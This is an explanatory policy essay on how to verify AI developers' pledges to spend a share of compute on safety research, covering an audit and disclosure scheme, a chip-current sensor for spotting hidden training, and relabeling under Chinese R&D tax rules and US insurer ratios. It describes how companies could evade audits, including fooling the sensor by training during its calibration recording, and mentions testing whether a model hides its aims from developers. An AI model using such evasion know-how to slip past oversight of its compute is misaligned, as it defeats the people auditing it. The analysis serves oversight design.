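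The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait for evidence of danger. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers or to safety work. Waiting avoids moving resources too early, but the safety team might then have to put a large amount of compute to use at short notice. Setting a small minimum share for safety now, and a larger one at a stated threshold, would give the team time to hire.

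## How could a safety share be checked, and how could it be gamed?

A minimum safety share would achieve little if developers could meet it by relabeling existing work as safety. To enforce one, an auditor would have to know what a developer's chips were doing and decide which of that work counted as safety. Anthropic calculated its 6 percent itself and says the method still needs independent verification. There is now a detailed proposal for how to verify a safety share, and tax authorities and health regulators have enforced similar ratios in other industries for years.

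### Dean and Larsen's scheme

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, verified compute allocation disclosure, each developer would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the report. They published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

The company would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would record how many chip-hours the job used, on what type of chip, when and for whom. An entry for a research job would also identify its code and data. For a customer's request, the company would log the model, the amount of text and whether it later trained on the result. AI agents start some jobs and can then start others, so the log would link each of these jobs to the agent that launched it.

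Next, the company would convert its different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents. Suppose Larch has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are three times as fast, and gives its safety team 200 of the old ones. The team has 10 percent of the chips but 5 percent of the computing power. The right conversion ratio also depends on the job. If the new chips are four times as fast at serving customers but twice as fast at training, Larch could report anything from 4 to 6.7 percent. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could redo the calculation.

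AI models and people would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work would include experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with either. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle.

Dean and Larsen count projects that improve both safety and capabilities as capability work because they want to verify limits on capability research. A developer under such a limit would have good reason to describe each project by its safety benefits. Under their rule, an auditor doesn't have to decide which benefit is larger. They admit that there are many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capability work.

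The strict rule is less suitable for measuring a safety share because it could discourage useful research. Suppose Larch can fund either a project that would make its next model much easier to supervise and slightly more capable, or one that would improve safety a little without improving capabilities. Only the less useful project would raise its reported safety share. Reporting mixed work on a separate line would reduce this problem.

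### What the public would see

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure roughly every two weeks. Besides the shares, it would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would select these at random, with each project's chance proportional to its compute, so splitting a large project into many small ones wouldn't help to hide it.

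The table shows how well such a sample might work if the company has many projects of similar size. The last column assumes that readers recognize a mislabeled project from its description only one time in five.

| Share of the compute outside the capability category that really went to capability work | Chance that the sample includes such a project | Chance that readers notice one |
|---|---|---|
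| 2% | 45% | 11% |
| 5% | 79% | 26% |
| 10% | 96% | 45% |
| 25% | Almost 100% | 79% |

A single report could easily miss a small amount of mislabeling. But if Larch mislabeled 2 percent of this compute all year, and each report sampled new projects, readers would have about a 96 percent chance of noticing at least one example.

Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal risk. They would first put the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 requires large developers to follow, then move it to financial filings or a law with serious penalties. The later step matters more because SB 53's maximum fine is small for these companies. Liability would discourage executives from lying and give them a reason to find out whether their own staff were misleading them. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who had to vouch for the figures would order a lot of internal checking.

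### What could an audit miss?

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check both that the compute it can see is divided as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen stress that a company might evade the first check by filing capability work under another heading, and the second by using compute that doesn't appear in its accounts.

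A company's report could leave out some research without anyone lying. A researcher at Larch might pay for access to a competitor's model and use it to write training data. The competitor's accounts would record that computing as serving a customer, and the work would not appear in Larch's logs. Lifland adds that a company's own public model could do research that the company later uses. Dean and Larsen would have each report state explicitly that the company is not doing such things. Staff would then have to ask whether it is, and concealing it would require a false statement.

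They don't think their basic scheme is robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have a lot to gain by cheating. They argue that more thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, though this is an estimate for a system nobody has built.

Miscounting 6 percent of a developer's total compute could change its safety share slightly or greatly, depending on which compute is miscounted. Suppose Larch has 100 units of compute and reports using 60 for research, including 6 for safety, a safety share of 10 percent. The true share is 9.1 percent if the auditor has missed another 6 units of capability research, but zero if the 6 units reported as safety research are really capability work.

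For a safety minimum, mislabeled projects are therefore a much bigger concern than hidden chips. This makes the auditor's job easier in one way, because the auditor could concentrate on the fairly small number of projects the company calls safety. To enforce a cap on capability research, the auditor would have to account for nearly every chip.

Physical sensors could help find hidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a coil outside a chip recorded the current the chip drew over 23.4 hours while idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and running a model, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work,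 the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals. The rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson found a more serious weakness. The detector learns from a recording of permitted work, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may treat training as normal and miss it later.

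Even a perfect sensor of this kind could not measure a safety share, because safety researchers also train models and the current doesn't show what the training is for. A sensor would be more useful for confirming that chips reported as idle are idle, or that a cluster reported as serving customers isn't being used for training.

### Chinese firms and the research threshold

When companies are rewarded for reaching a spending ratio, some relabel existing spending so that it counts. China's InnoCom program lets qualifying firms pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent (33 percent for domestic firms before 2008). To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development.

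Suppose a firm has sales of 1,000, profits of 100 and research spending of 25, and needs research spending of 30 to qualify for a tax break. If it reclassifies 5 of its office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 25 to 15 without any change in what it does.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Since 2008 the R&D threshold for the tax cut has depended on a firm's size, and firms in each size group clustered at their own threshold and not at the others. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008 and did not cluster then, but they began to cluster at 3 percent once the government abolished those rates. The tax cut seems to be the only plausible cause of this pattern.

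| Annual sales | Research needed, as a share of sales | Rise in reported research among firms near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative spending at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The last column shows evidence of relabeling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, with items such as office salaries and travel. Firms that reported just enough research to qualify also reported unusually low spending on everything else under that heading. Among large firms, this shortfall equaled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

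Chen and colleagues use a model of how firms choose between real research and relabeling to estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled. They also estimate that the program increased real research. Some firms may have moved money from administration to research, or started to count research they had previously overlooked, and in those cases the drop in administrative spending would not be a sign of gaming.

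The relabeling happened even though firms had to apply for the tax cut and pass a special audit. Tax officials held invoices from firms' suppliers, which made it hard to invent an expense, but an invoice doesn't show whether a business trip was for research. An auditor at an AI developer would have the same problem, because a cloud provider's bill can confirm how many chips Larch rented but not what Larch did with them.

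Chen and colleagues argue that when relabeling is common, a threshold can work better than a tax credit for every firm that does research, because inspectors can concentrate on the firms that apply. There are so few leading AI developers that inspectors could examine each one closely.

### American health insurers and the 80 percent rule

A rule for American health insurers is closer in form to a minimum safety share. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required them to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent in the market for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers, so one subject to the 80 percent minimum that spends $79 of every $100 in premiums this way owes them $1.

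*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had historically been below the minimum with insurers that already met it. The rule raised spending on claims by 7 percent for individual policies at insurers that had been below the minimum. For group policies, the estimate was 2 percent, with a wide margin of error. Premiums did not fall, although Congress had intended the rule to lower them.

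An insurer at 79 percent is better off letting claims rise than bargaining with hospitals, because it would have to refund whatever it saved. Cicala and colleagues found that administrative spending changed too little for relabeling to explain the increase, so most of the extra money went to claims. They don't say whether customers were better or worse off, since some may have received more generous coverage.

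A safety minimum could lead to similar waste even if no work is mislabeled. If Larch must use a tenth of its research compute for safety, it has less reason to run its safety experiments efficiently. An experiment that needs 100,000 chip-hours might take 200,000 with careless code, and all 200,000 would count toward the minimum.

Some insurers manipulated the medical loss ratio. Davenport's *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting* describes bonuses that insurers paid to doctors and hospitals when the insurer missed the minimum ratio, regardless of the quality of care. According to federal regulators, these bonuses inflated paid claims by 30 to 40 percent in some cases. Other insurers reported marketing, lobbying, travel and entertainment as quality improvement.

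Overhead caused more ordinary disputes. HHS (2022), the US health department, complained that insurers were counting fixed costs they would have paid anyway as quality improvement, often without an accurate way to work out what share belonged there. This made them look better than competitors that reported only direct costs. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) therefore limited the category to direct expenses, such as the salaries of staff who do the work. Insurers could no longer include a portion of their spending on office space, marketing or the computers that mainly process claims.

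The same rule would work for compute. Larch could count the chip-hours that named safety projects used, but not a portion of its idle machines. Writing the rule down at the start would be wise, since American regulators were still tightening their definition eleven years after the minimum took effect.

For a few years, insurers could claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending instead of itemizing it. A federal court struck down this option in 2021. A flat allowance removes the incentive to inflate the figure, but it gives the same credit to an insurer that spends nothing on quality.

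The refunds were also an improvement on earlier state rules. Before the Affordable Care Act, 29 states had some minimum, but Cicala and colleagues found little sign of strong enforcement. Officials often looked at an insurer's forecasts when it asked to raise premiums, but did not later check what it had spent. In 2010, in states with a minimum of at least 75 percent for individual policies, more than 40 percent of individual coverage was in plans below the minimum.

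### What counts as safety research?

Regulators could settle most arguments about insurers' overhead by writing a clearer rule. Safety research is harder to separate from capability research because the same result often serves both.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' general ability with their scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for measuring safety progress. It found that many of the safety scores closely followed ability. A developer could therefore report better results on such a test by training a more capable model, without doing any additional safety research. A benchmark that doesn't follow ability isn't necessarily good either, since it may measure nothing important.

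These correlations are more useful for judging claims about results than for classifying compute. More capable models tend to score higher on a safety test, but that doesn't show that research intended to raise the score makes models more capable. To decide whether a project belongs under safety, an auditor has to look at what the project does.

Even then, the answer depends on whether the auditor judges the work by its purpose or its effects. The table applies both rules to four kinds of project. The effects rule is Dean and Larsen's.

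| Project | By purpose | By effects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model hides its aims from its developer | Safety | Usually safety |
| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | Disputed | Capability |
| Making models cheaper to run so that monitoring costs less | Safety | Capability |
| Building an AI researcher to work on alignment | Safety | Capability |

The last project was the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so under the effects rule, much of the compute in the best-known safety pledge might not have counted as safety compute. But a rule based on purpose would let a developer count almost anything by saying it was done for safety.

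Publishing a range would be more honest than choosing one rule for counting mixed projects. If 6 percent of Larch's research compute goes to clear safety research and another 5 percent to mixed projects, Larch could report a share of 6 to 11 percent. An auditor could classify a random sample of the same projects without seeing Larch's labels, then publish how often its labels matched Larch's. If the auditor classified a third of Larch's "clear" safety projects as mixed, the bottom of the range should fall to about 4 percent.

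### How much will outsiders get to see?

Logs are useful only if someone independent can read them. Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators in the company, and they could regularly check figures like the 6 percent. A visiting auditor might see only the weeks the company had prepared for.

When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, its staff saw far more than the public ever has. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers learned METR's conclusion and had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

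Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help competitors. That is defensible, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a compute share, because a competitor would learn little from one percentage and Anthropic has already published one.

Lifland considers verification essential and publication desirable but less necessary. That may be right for an agreement among companies to slow down, where a regulator could act on a private report. It is less convincing for a voluntary pledge, because a company that breaks one risks little except its reputation, which a confidential finding doesn't damage.

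Public arguments about Anthropic currently rely on lists of things the company has done. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes one such argument between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's grievances included $500 billion in compute deals and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied with a list of choices that he said had cost the company a great deal, such as strict biological safeguards and a recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's list. Outsiders can't properly compare the two lists because they don't know what most of the items cost.

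Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing figures if their contracts let them choose which logs to inspect and let them publish disagreements without the developer's approval. Every report should also list what the evaluators asked for and did not get. Who appoints the evaluators also matters, because an evaluator whom the developer selects, pays and can dismiss is in a weak position to report that the safety team received half of what was promised. When China reformed its tax program in 2008, it strengthened enforcement by moving certification from local science ministries to three national bodies.

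### A checklist for pledges

Suppose Larch announces that it "will dedicate 20 percent of its compute to safety over the next three years and report on its progress". The table shows which of six things this pledge includes, and it includes a suggested version that an auditor could verify.

| What to check | Larch's pledge | A version an auditor could verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | 20 percent | At least 10 percent |
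| **Total** | "Its compute", which could mean today's or each year's, for research or for everything | All research compute in each quarter, in H100 equivalents |
| **Period** | Three years, with no interim deadlines | Every quarter for three years |
| **Definition** | "Safety", which could include filters and ordinary product work | Chip-hours used by named safety research projects, with filters and mixed work reported separately |
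| **Verifier** | Larch | An auditor chosen by a regulator, with access to the logs and the right to publish |
| **Penalty** | None | A payment to outside safety researchers of at least twice the rental price of the missing compute |

Like the insurers' refunds, this penalty grows with the shortfall. It is twice the rental price because the auditor might miss half of all shortfalls. When compute is scarce, Larch may value the chips above their rental price, and the penalty would then have to be higher.

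The amount is the most prominent part of the pledge but the least informative by itself. Suppose Larch has 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third, and uses half for research and half for serving customers. It could interpret its announcement as a promise of a fifth of its first-year compute, or 20 units over all three years. Filters that took 4 percent of the customer-serving compute would use 14 units. If training models to follow instructions took another 6, Larch would have kept its promise without funding any safety research. The version in the last column promises half the percentage but would guarantee safety researchers 35 units.
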